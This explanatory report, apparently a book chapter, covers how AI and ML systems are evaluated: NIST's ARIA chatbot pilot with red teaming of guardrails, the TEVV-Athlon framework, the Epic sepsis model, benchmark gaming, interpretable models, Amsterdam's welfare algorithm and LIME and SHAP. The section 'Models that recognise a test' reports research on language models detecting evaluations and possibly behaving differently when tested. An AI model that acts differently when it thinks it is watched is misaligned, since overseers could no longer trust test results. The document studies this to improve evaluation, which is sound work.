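The plan had rules for both kinds of mistake. A chatbot violated its *guardrails* if it released prohibited content, and also if it withheld permitted content, so it couldn't pass the spoiler test by refusing to discuss television. Testers tried each application in three ways:

- In *model testing*, an engineer ran a short script to check whether the application did what its developer claimed. One script asked about the love interests of two characters in *Friends* while ruling out anything after episode 22 of season 4, shortly before the two become a couple.
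- In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its guardrails. They described their strategies, and trained assessors judged whether the attacks had succeeded.
- In *field testing*, people used the application for ordinary purposes and then filled in a questionnaire about it, including whether they would cook the meal or take the trip.

The proxies let NIST study how people extract forbidden information without handling anything dangerous itself, and it can reuse them for years. Their construct validity is doubtful because developers train their models to refuse questions about biological weapons, but hardly any train them to withhold the ending of a sitcom. How a chatbot handles plot twists may therefore not predict how safely it handles questions about pathogens.

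Seven annotators then read 508 dialogues and made 1,582 annotations, according to NIST (2025). Four of the annotators assessed risk, and the most important question was whether the application had violated a guardrail. They answered yes in 185 of 964 risk assessments and no in 445. The other 334, more than a third, produced no verdict, either because the annotator couldn't tell (111) or because the answer to an earlier question meant the annotator never reached this one (223).

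The training slides, *ARIA Annotation*, describe how annotators gave feedback and went through calibration, followed by a secondary review of their work. The calibrated results contain 49 violations and 218 non-violations. Among clear answers, the share of violations fell from 29% before calibration to 18% afterwards. An evaluator with a pass limit of 25% would therefore have failed the applications before calibration and passed them after it. The calibrated set is less than half the size of the earlier one, so some of the drop may come from a different mix of dialogues. An outsider would also need to know how often two annotators disagreed about the same dialogue to judge how far to trust either figure, and the totals don't include this.

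### Recomputing a measurement tree

NIST combined all these judgements into one score per application with a *measurement tree*. Individual answers sit at the bottom, and each level above summarises the one below, so that a reader can trace the top score back to the answers. Every score runs from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk. These are the published scores for application B, which did the spoiler task:

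| Testing level | Annotators | Testers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 2.29 | – | 2.29 |
| Red teaming | 3.75 | 3.34 | 3.55 |
| Field testing | 3.58 | 5.00 | 4.29 |
| Overall | | | 4.29 |

The combined score for each testing level is the average of the annotators' and testers' scores, and the overall score is the highest of the three combined scores. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) confirms these rules and adds that most scores lower in the tree are also averages, although for field testing NIST sometimes used the median, the middle value when the answers are in order.

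This exception determined application B's result. The field testers' scores on five questions were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00, which have a median of 5.00 but an average of 3.33. If NIST had used the average, the field-testing score would have been 3.46, and the overall score would have been the red-teaming score of 3.55. If NIST had also averaged the three testing levels instead of taking the highest, the overall score would have been about 3.1. All of these methods are defensible, so the evaluator should choose one before seeing the answers.

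The three scores of 5.00 came from questions about whether the chatbot was helpful, complete and satisfying. On a seven-point scale converted to run from 0 to 10, the middle answer becomes 5.00, so the testers were apparently lukewarm. The 0.00 means they strongly disagreed that the chatbot had revealed spoilers. Application B therefore got its overall risk score largely because testers found it mediocre, although they thought it had done well at the one thing the scenario was supposed to test. NIST called the construct "validity and reliability", which is broad enough to include both, but someone who saw only the 4.29 might well conclude that the chatbot had revealed spoilers.

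Taking the highest score prevents good results in one kind of testing from hiding bad results in another. But it also favours whichever score is most inflated by chance. Application C, a meal planner, scored 6.30 overall because of its model testing, although it scored only 3.39 in red-teaming and 2.80 in field testing. The script for that task had eight prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that these high scores came from small samples. They offer several possible explanations for the gap, including that users missed problems the annotators noticed, or that the scripted prompts didn't resemble the way people plan meals.

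Some items may not have measured much. The three published applications all scored 4.69 for superfluous content in red teaming, although they were different models doing different tasks. The pilot produced only 65 annotations in this item's category.

Greenberg and colleagues don't rank the applications, because the methods were still at the pilot stage and the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. The field testing also involved only 19 people. Another weakness of the pilot as an example of planning is that NIST waited until the testing was over to match its questions to the construct they were supposed to measure. NIST says it can do this at the design stage in future. Even with honest evaluators, matching the questions afterwards makes it hard to know whether they would have looked equally suitable if the answers had been different.

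### TEVV-Athlon and the planning manual

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft method NIST published in August 2026, starts with planning. Its name comes from "test, evaluation, verification and validation" and from sporting contests such as the decathlon. An organisation assembles its own evaluation from *Events* and *Tools*, which produce data on *Blocks* that relate to the concepts it wants to measure. For the bank, one Block might be refusals caused by late bills. Rescoring the files and making the trial loans could be Events, and the software that deletes the late bills could be a Tool.

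The work has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists by name:

- *Articulate and organize*: the organisation states what it wants to learn. The bank would write down its claim about late bills here, along with the decision that depends on it.
- *Define and construct*: it chooses what to measure and how. The bank would pick its indicators, sample size and limits.
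- *Apply and measure*: it runs the tests.
- *Synthesize and interrogate*: it works out what the results mean for the decision, including what they leave open.

NIST's draft framework, which was open for comment until 6 October, has no standard set of tests for every system, because a test suited to a credit model would make little sense for a chatbot. Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, regards this flexibility as a strength. He has seen organisations become good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk, and he expects auditors and executives to push for a standard version. They have a reasonable case, because if every bank designs its own tests, a supervisor can't compare one bank's tests with another's, and a bank can make its own tests easy. The framework would need someone outside the bank to review the plan before the tests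 begin.

In September NIST followed up with the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which it describes as an outline of the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. The manual is meant for people who want to use the approach on their own applications. Few organisations will be able to copy the pilot in full, because it needs recruited testers and trained annotators as well as engineers, but a bank could use the pilot's three levels of testing on a chatbot.

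### The Epic sepsis model

An evaluation can use thousands of cases and still mislead. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold a model that was supposed to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic reported that the model had an *area under the curve* of between 0.76 and 0.83. This common measure is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

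Wong and colleagues tested the model independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and counted only predictions made before sepsis began. The model's score fell to 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, it missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It also raised alerts for 18% of all patients, only about one in eight of whom had sepsis. The model caught only 183 patients with sepsis, or 7%, whom doctors had missed.

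Epic disputed the findings, arguing that hospitals need to tune the model to their own patients. STAT, a health news site, reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022) that the company had since adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders as a warning sign. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it.

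The antibiotics point to a failure of construct validity. A doctor who orders them may already suspect sepsis, so a model that uses the order as a clue can score well without telling the doctor anything new. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues re-examined the original model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). When they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. When they counted only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, this fell to 62%. When they counted only those made before the first order for a blood culture, which doctors use to look for infection, the model did about as well as guessing. Epic's customers wanted early warning, which a test over the whole stay doesn't measure. The bank could make the same mistake by testing its model with information that reaches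 a credit record only after a borrower has begun to miss payments.

### One good answer and many

A language model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, so an evaluator who asks each question only once will not notice the inconsistency.

A model that always fails the same 3% of questions has the same average score as one that fails a random 3% each time. If each question is asked ten times, the first model answers 97% of them correctly all ten times, but the second does so for only about 74%. In the bank's chatbot, constant errors would be easier to find and fix, whereas random ones would eventually affect almost any kind of customer. A plan for testing a language model should therefore specify how many times to ask each question and count the worst answer as well as the average.

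Princeton University researchers have made a similar recommendation to NIST. They measured 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, using twelve measures of reliability from safety-critical engineering, and concluded that accuracy is necessary but not enough. They call their findings preliminary. The bank's credit model is a fixed formula that always returns the same score for the same file, so repeating a test on it would reveal nothing new. The useful test is to change the file slightly, such as by altering the income by one euro.

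### Scores that become targets

Suppose the bank tells its provider that the model must pass the late-bill test. The provider could remove small late bills from the model's inputs. Deleting a bill would then never change a decision, so the model would pass. But it may still refuse the same applicants if it gives more weight to overdraft fees instead and people who pay a bill late often have those fees too. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the idea that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to Marks, the draft of TEVV-Athlon also discusses this law and recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including tests in real use.

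A developer can also get a better score just by testing many versions of a model and keeping the best one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the best result among them would be about two standard errors above their true level by luck. The company that sold the bank its model kept the version with the best average accuracy after many rounds of training, so the model's reported accuracy is probably somewhat too high for the same reason. The bank can correct for this by testing the chosen version again on files that were not used to choose it.

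Benchmark questions can also end up in a language model's training data. In July 2026, NIST started a testing programme that keeps its test data away from developers, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This prevents a model from having seen the answers, but it doesn't help if the secret questions differ from what the bank's customers ask.

### Models that recognise a test

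In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a language model might behave differently during tests even if nobody intended it to, because tests often look artificial.

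*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models read 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and estimated how likely each was to come from an evaluation. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a test above a real interaction 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well do better. The experiment shows that the models had the information to behave differently in tests, but not that they did so. Even so, an evaluator who sees good behaviour in an obviously artificial test can't tell whether it would continue in ordinary use.

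More realistic tests help, and the bank could build some from real customer conversations with the names removed. It should also keep checking conversations after launch, with the same judges and the same definition of a misleading answer, and compare the rate of misleading conversations with the rate in testing. If the chatbot misleads customers in 2% of test conversations and 4% of real ones, the bank will need to check about 1,140 of each to have a good chance of noticing the difference.

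## Models simple enough to read

The bank planned to rescore 2,500 files to find out how often a single late bill decides a refusal. If its model is simple enough, an employee could find the cause of such refusals by reading the model. She might notice that it deducts as many points for one missed payment as for ten. She would still need the rescoring to learn how many people this affects.

### Points-based scorecards

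A scorecard gives an applicant a few whole-number points for each fact about her and adds them up. This one, with invented numbers, uses the bank's three inputs:

| Input | Applicant's situation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | Everyone | 4 |
| Yearly income | Under €20,000 | −1 |
| | €20,000 to €40,000 | 0 |
| | Over €40,000 | +1 |
| Debt | Under €10,000 | 0 |
| | €10,000 or more | −1 |
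| Missed payments in the past two years | None | 0 |
| | One or more | −2 |

Suppose an applicant earns €28,000 a year, owes €12,000 and has missed one payment. Her score is 4 + 0 − 1 − 2 = 1. The bank converts a score *s* into a chance of repayment with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), which gives 73% for 1 point, 88% for 2 and 95% for 3. If the bank requires at least 2 points, it refuses her.

Without the missed payment, she would have had 3 points and got the loan. Someone with the same income and debt but ten missed payments would also have scored 1. The bank could distinguish between them by deducting 1 point for a single missed payment and 3 for more. She would then pass with 2 points, but the bank would have to use past loans to check that the new points predict repayment at least as well as the old ones.

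Experts wrote scorecards by hand long before machine learning, and these could be unfair even though they were readable. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) mentions one from 1928 that predicted whether people would violate parole and counted it against them if they were recent immigrants.

Software can now choose the points from data. The easy way is to fit a logistic regression, which gives each input a fractional weight, and round the weights, but Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, warns that this tends to lose accuracy. A program named RiskSLIM instead searches the whole numbers from −10 to 10 for the points that minimise:

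average prediction error + λ × number of lines in the scorecard

The error term penalises confident mistakes most heavily, and λ sets the penalty for each extra line. Ten possible lines allow 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, scorecards. RiskSLIM can rule out large groups of them without trying each one, and often finishes within minutes.

### Rule lists and sparse decision trees

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a person determines the prediction. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether someone leaving jail in Florida will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, then for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. On data from one Florida county, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than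 130 factors.

A decision tree uses similar questions, but each answer leads to a different next question. Older programs build trees greedily, picking the most useful first question, then the next, and never reconsidering. Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS, which produced the Florida list, minimises the share of people misclassified plus λ times the number of rules, and proves that no better list exists under that formula. If λ is 0.01, a rule must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. The bank should be careful when choosing λ, because this value would exclude a rule that corrected 20 of 2,500 decisions (0.8%), even if all 20 people were under 25.

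In a rule list, one fact can decide the outcome. If the bank's first rule refuses anyone with two missed payments, a high income can't make up for them, as it might in a scorecard.

### Generalised additive models

A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves. Its formula is:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + ... + fₙ(xₙ)

For the bank, y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if she doesn't, so E[y], the expected value of y, is her chance of repaying. The function g converts that chance *p* into ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), a scale on which contributions can be added. The constant b is the starting score, each x is an input, and each f turns one input into a contribution to the score. The scorecard above has this form, with b = 4 and a step function for each f. If every f is a straight line, the model is a logistic regression. A curve can fit patterns that a straight line can't. For example, it might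 rise steeply up to an income of €30,000 and then flatten, because further income hardly changes whether people repay.

The *explainable boosting machine*, developed by Microsoft Research, is a popular version. It starts with the same prediction for everyone. It then fits a tiny decision tree to the remaining errors using only one input, such as missed payments, and adds a small part of the tree's correction to the prediction. It does the same with income, then debt, and repeats this cycle thousands of times. Since each tree uses a single input, the software can add up all the trees for income and draw them as one graph. It can also include a few terms that combine two inputs, such as debt and income, because the significance of a €12,000 debt depends on a person's income. People can read these terms as heat maps.

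Larger models are harder to read. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people models to work through by hand and found that they made more mistakes as the number of operations grew. Almost anyone can check the bank's three inputs, but a model with 60 graphs takes careful study.

### Asthma and the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, American researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. But another model trained on the data, a set of readable rules, included a rule that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked doctors about the rule, and the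 doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they were less likely to die than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home might have denied asthmatic patients the treatment that had lowered their risk.

The researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they chose logistic regression instead because the network might contain similar patterns that nobody knew about. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and fitted an additive model with ten two-input terms. One of the model's 56 graphs plainly showed the asthma pattern again. The model also assigned lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease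 or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care. Removing the asthma term might have lowered the model's measured accuracy. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the original model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under existing care. The model needs repair only if doctors use it to decide what care to give.

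An expert can repair the model by deleting the graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But the data can't show how far to raise it, since they include few asthmatics who went without the extra treatment. The graph also didn't show why the pattern was dangerous. Doctors saw the danger because they knew how hospitals treat asthma.

### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box models afterwards. She reasons that an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, so an explanation that can't replace the black box must be wrong in some cases.

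She also argues that typing errors are less of a problem for simple models. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. A person who can follow the calculation is also more likely to notice that an error changed the result.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for tables of data whose columns mean something, such as income or age. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on any fixed set of data. The team gained more by reading its models to find and correct faulty data and false assumptions. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, organisers told entrants to build a black-box model of loan defaults and then explain it. One team built an additive model instead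 and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes.

Her theoretical argument concerns the *Rashomon set*, which contains all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. It is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Suppose the bank's best model misjudges 6% of applicants, and the bank accepts any model that misjudges up to 6.5%. Many different formulas probably qualify, because the bank's past loans are too few to single out one correct formula. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to contain a formula simple enough to read.

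This makes a readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one, and finding it can take a lot of computing. Much also depends on what counts as nearly as accurate, since half a percentage point is 250 people a year for this bank. The argument also implies that if many models are about equally accurate but refuse different people, the bank can't justify a refusal by saying its model was the most accurate available. Rudin, however, sees having several models to choose from as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them.

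She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

### What readability costs in accuracy

The evidence on credit has shifted since Rudin wrote. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. TabPFN-3 came first, with an average area under the curve of 0.764, and CatBoost was the best conventional method, with 0.750. TabPFN-3 is a *tabular foundation model*, a neural network that its developers train in advance on a vast number of tables. A bank gives it past loans and a new application together, and it predicts the outcome without further training. CatBoost is a *boosted-tree* program that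 adds up many decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones.

Further experiments by Baesens and colleagues, in which they left every method on its default settings, included logistic regression, which banks have long used as a reference:

| Area under the curve | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 750 loans to learn from | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| Large datasets, 15% of borrowers default | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
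| The same datasets, 0.25% default | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

The middle row counts against Rudin's claim. Given 1,000 pairs of borrowers, each with one who defaulted and one who repaid, CatBoost would rank about 54 more pairs correctly than logistic regression, a difference a lender would notice. When data or defaults were scarce, however, logistic regression did about as well as CatBoost. It was also better at estimating how many borrowers would default overall. Its predicted default rate was off by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, while TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.4 points. Banks can correct such a bias in a separate step.

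Logistic regression is a weak representative of readable models because it can only fit straight lines. The comparison did not include an explainable boosting machine. In the pneumonia data, the additive model with two-input terms scored 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. In a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the additive model and boosted trees both scored 0.78, and logistic regression scored 0.75. A good additive model would therefore probably close much of the gap in credit scoring too, but it still needs to be tested against the newest black boxes.

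*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best for yes-or-no questions such as whether a borrower will repay, so a bank has to try several. The study included no black-box models, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. Models built to stay small took significantly longer to train.

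Researchers claim that some newer methods are both accurate and interpretable. In *xRFM*, Beaglehole and Belkin (2025) present a method they describe as natively interpretable. They report that it had the best results on 100 datasets with numerical outcomes and did better than boosted trees on 200 classification datasets. It shows which inputs its predictions respond to, but nobody could work out an applicant's score by hand, as they could with the scorecard. Tabular foundation models are even harder to read. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) says that researchers have very limited understanding of how these models arrive at a prediction.

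Rudin was too confident that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, but her weaker proposal is still a good one. The bank's data has only three inputs, so there are few patterns that only a complex model could capture. The bank could fit an additive model and a boosted-tree model to the same files and publish both results. If the additive model made 50 more wrong decisions a year, the bank would at least know how much accuracy it was giving up for a model its staff can read.

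This choice doesn't exist for images and text. A single pixel means nothing, so a short formula of pixels wouldn't help anyone. Baesens and colleagues describe deep neural networks as uncontested in both fields. Rudin's alternative for images is a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. For example, it identifies a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in its training images. She reports accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. A person can check the comparisons, but the part of the network that measures resemblance is still a black box. No readable model can answer customers' questions as the bank's chatbot does.

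### Whether people catch a readable model's mistakes

Unlike the doctors in the pneumonia project, a bank employee with a queue of applications doesn't have time to study a rule and discuss it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people to test whether seeing a model's formula helps in such a situation.

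Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, some were given a model with two inputs and others one with eight. Half of each group saw the model's formula and half saw only the predicted price. Another group had no model. For the apartments used in the comparisons, both models predicted nearly the same prices, so any difference in people's answers came from what they could see.

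People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, even though everyone would have done better on average by accepting the price the model predicted.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003), and it appeared again when 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to a tenth.

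In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the formula did worse than the others when there was no warning, but about as well when there was one. The researchers concluded that the formula had probably overloaded people with numbers and distracted them from the apartment itself.

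The participants were members of the public pricing homes, and experienced loan officers might do better. Still, the bank shouldn't assume that showing employees the scorecard will make them catch its errors. It could flag unusual applications and have employees judge an application before they see the score. The formula did help the researchers, who noticed the weight on bathrooms and used it to invent an apartment that the model would get wrong.

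### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a model named Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors. Its caseworkers were referring applicants to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. The Netherlands also had reason to be careful with algorithms, because the national government had used one to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

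The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the technical analysis, and Eileen Guo and Gabriel Geiger tell the story in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The city chose an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, and people made the final decision. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and admitted that its staff had chosen subjectively which cases to investigate. More than half of the training cases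 were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

Amsterdam did nearly everything that experts recommend. It carried out impact assessments on data protection and human rights, and its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not approve it. The committee's criticism led the city to drop age and several other inputs, but in March 2022 the committee called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate.

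The city then ran the model on nearly a year of recent applications, and experts checked its results without any consequences for the applicants. For the original model, Lighthouse Reports gives these figures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flags as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
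| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure and on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The figures imply that investigators thought about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants deserved investigation. When groups differ like this, no model that wrongly flags people can make all four measures equal for both groups. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

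The city found this bias only by comparing the model's results for each group. Nobody could have read it off the model's 15 graphs, because nationality wasn't an input and the bias must have come through inputs that differ between the groups. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

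To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people without one, and it did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data. Before the change, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and afterwards the gap almost vanished. But the gap in the second measure grew, as did the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

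In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at picking the right ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, so the bias had reversed. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cutoff, which the city could easily have changed, was too low, but has no simple explanation for the new bias. Chance may account for part of it. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, for example, a gap of at least that size would appear about one time in six even if men and women were equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

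The project team wanted another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because he would have found it hard to justify a model with such a bias. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Because the model was readable and the city shared it, the journalists could invent an applicant and see how each characteristic changed her score. A resident who thought it unfair to count her past addresses against her could have objected to that specifically. But the graphs could not show whether the old investigations were sound training data, or how the model would treat the next 1,600 applicants. They were also irrelevant to the Participation Council's main objection, that people should not be scored at all.

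Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, despite the bias it had found in their decisions. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as out of use. Its entry, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and still lists more equal treatment and better accuracy than staff among the model's advantages.

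## Explanations added to models that cannot be read

Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with a boosted-tree model because the new model ranks borrowers more accurately. No employee can follow hundreds of trees, but the bank still has to give refused applicants a reason. It can use a *post-hoc explanation*, which a second program produces by analysing the model's behaviour. The explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model computed. An applicant who receives one in a letter cannot check whether it is faithful.

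### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It explains one prediction at a time and treats the model as a sealed box. For a refused applicant, the program would:

1. make thousands of altered copies of her file, with different incomes, debts and missed payments
2. run the bank's model on every copy and record the predicted risk of default
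3. give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles her real file
4. fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to those predictions
5. report the inputs with the largest weights in the formula as the most important

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises:

Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the black-box model, each x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is the copy's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of inputs in the formula.

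Someone has to decide how quickly the weights fall as the copies become less similar, and that choice can change the explanation a lot. Suppose the model predicts a 10% risk for people with no missed payments, 30% for those with one, and 2 percentage points more for each additional one. The applicant has missed one. A straight line fitted to the predictions for zero, one and two missed payments rises by 11 points per payment, while one fitted to the predictions for zero to five rises by only 4.6. Each line is the best fit to its own set of copies, but neither shows that most of the increase in risk comes from the first missed payment. The steeper line also gives the applicant a risk of 24%, although the model predicted 30%.

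LIME also generates its copies at random, so two runs on the same file can produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook these sources of uncertainty.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a fair way to divide a payout among players who had earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the idea to models and called the result SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The players are the model's inputs, and the payout is the difference between the model's prediction for this applicant and its average prediction.

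Take an applicant with a large debt and some missed payments. The model's predicted risk of default depends on which of these facts it has:

| What the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Debt | 30% |
| Missed payments | 20% |
| Both | 60% |

The gap to divide is 50 points. If the model is given the debt first, the debt adds 20 points (from 10% to 30%). If it is given the missed payments first, the debt adds 40 (from 20% to 60%). Debt therefore receives the average, 30 points. Missed payments add 10 or 30 points, depending on the order, and receive 20.

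Another way to see it is that debt alone adds 20 points and missed payments alone add 10, which leaves 20 points that appear only when someone has both. SHAP splits those 20 points equally. The general formula for input *i* out of *n* is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*, and v(S) is the model's prediction from the inputs in S alone. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half.

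Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of sharing out the points has three properties, which *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists as local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the shares add up to the prediction. Missingness means that an absent input gets nothing. Consistency means that an input's share can't fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before in every combination with other inputs. LIME doesn't guarantee that its weights add up to any particular total, as the 24% above illustrates.

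The proof takes the four predicted risks as given, though, and the bank has to choose how to calculate them. A model can't usually run with a blank where the debt should be. SHAP fills the gap with values from other people's files and averages the resulting predictions, so the answer depends on who those people are. In the example, the bank compared the applicant with borrowers who have small debts and no missed payments. Here is the same applicant, with the same model, against two other groups:

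| Comparison group (nobody has missed payments) | Neither known | Debt known | Missed payments known | Both known | Debt receives | Missed payments receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a large debt | 10% | 30% | 20% | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Half have a large debt | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 15 | 25 |
| Everyone has a large debt | 30% | 30% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 30 |

Debt is the main reason for her high risk in the top row but not a reason at all in the bottom row. All the figures are correct. They differ because the top row compares her with the bank's safest customers and the bottom row compares her with other people in debt. She needs to know which comparison group was used, so a letter that says "mainly your debt" without naming the group is incomplete.

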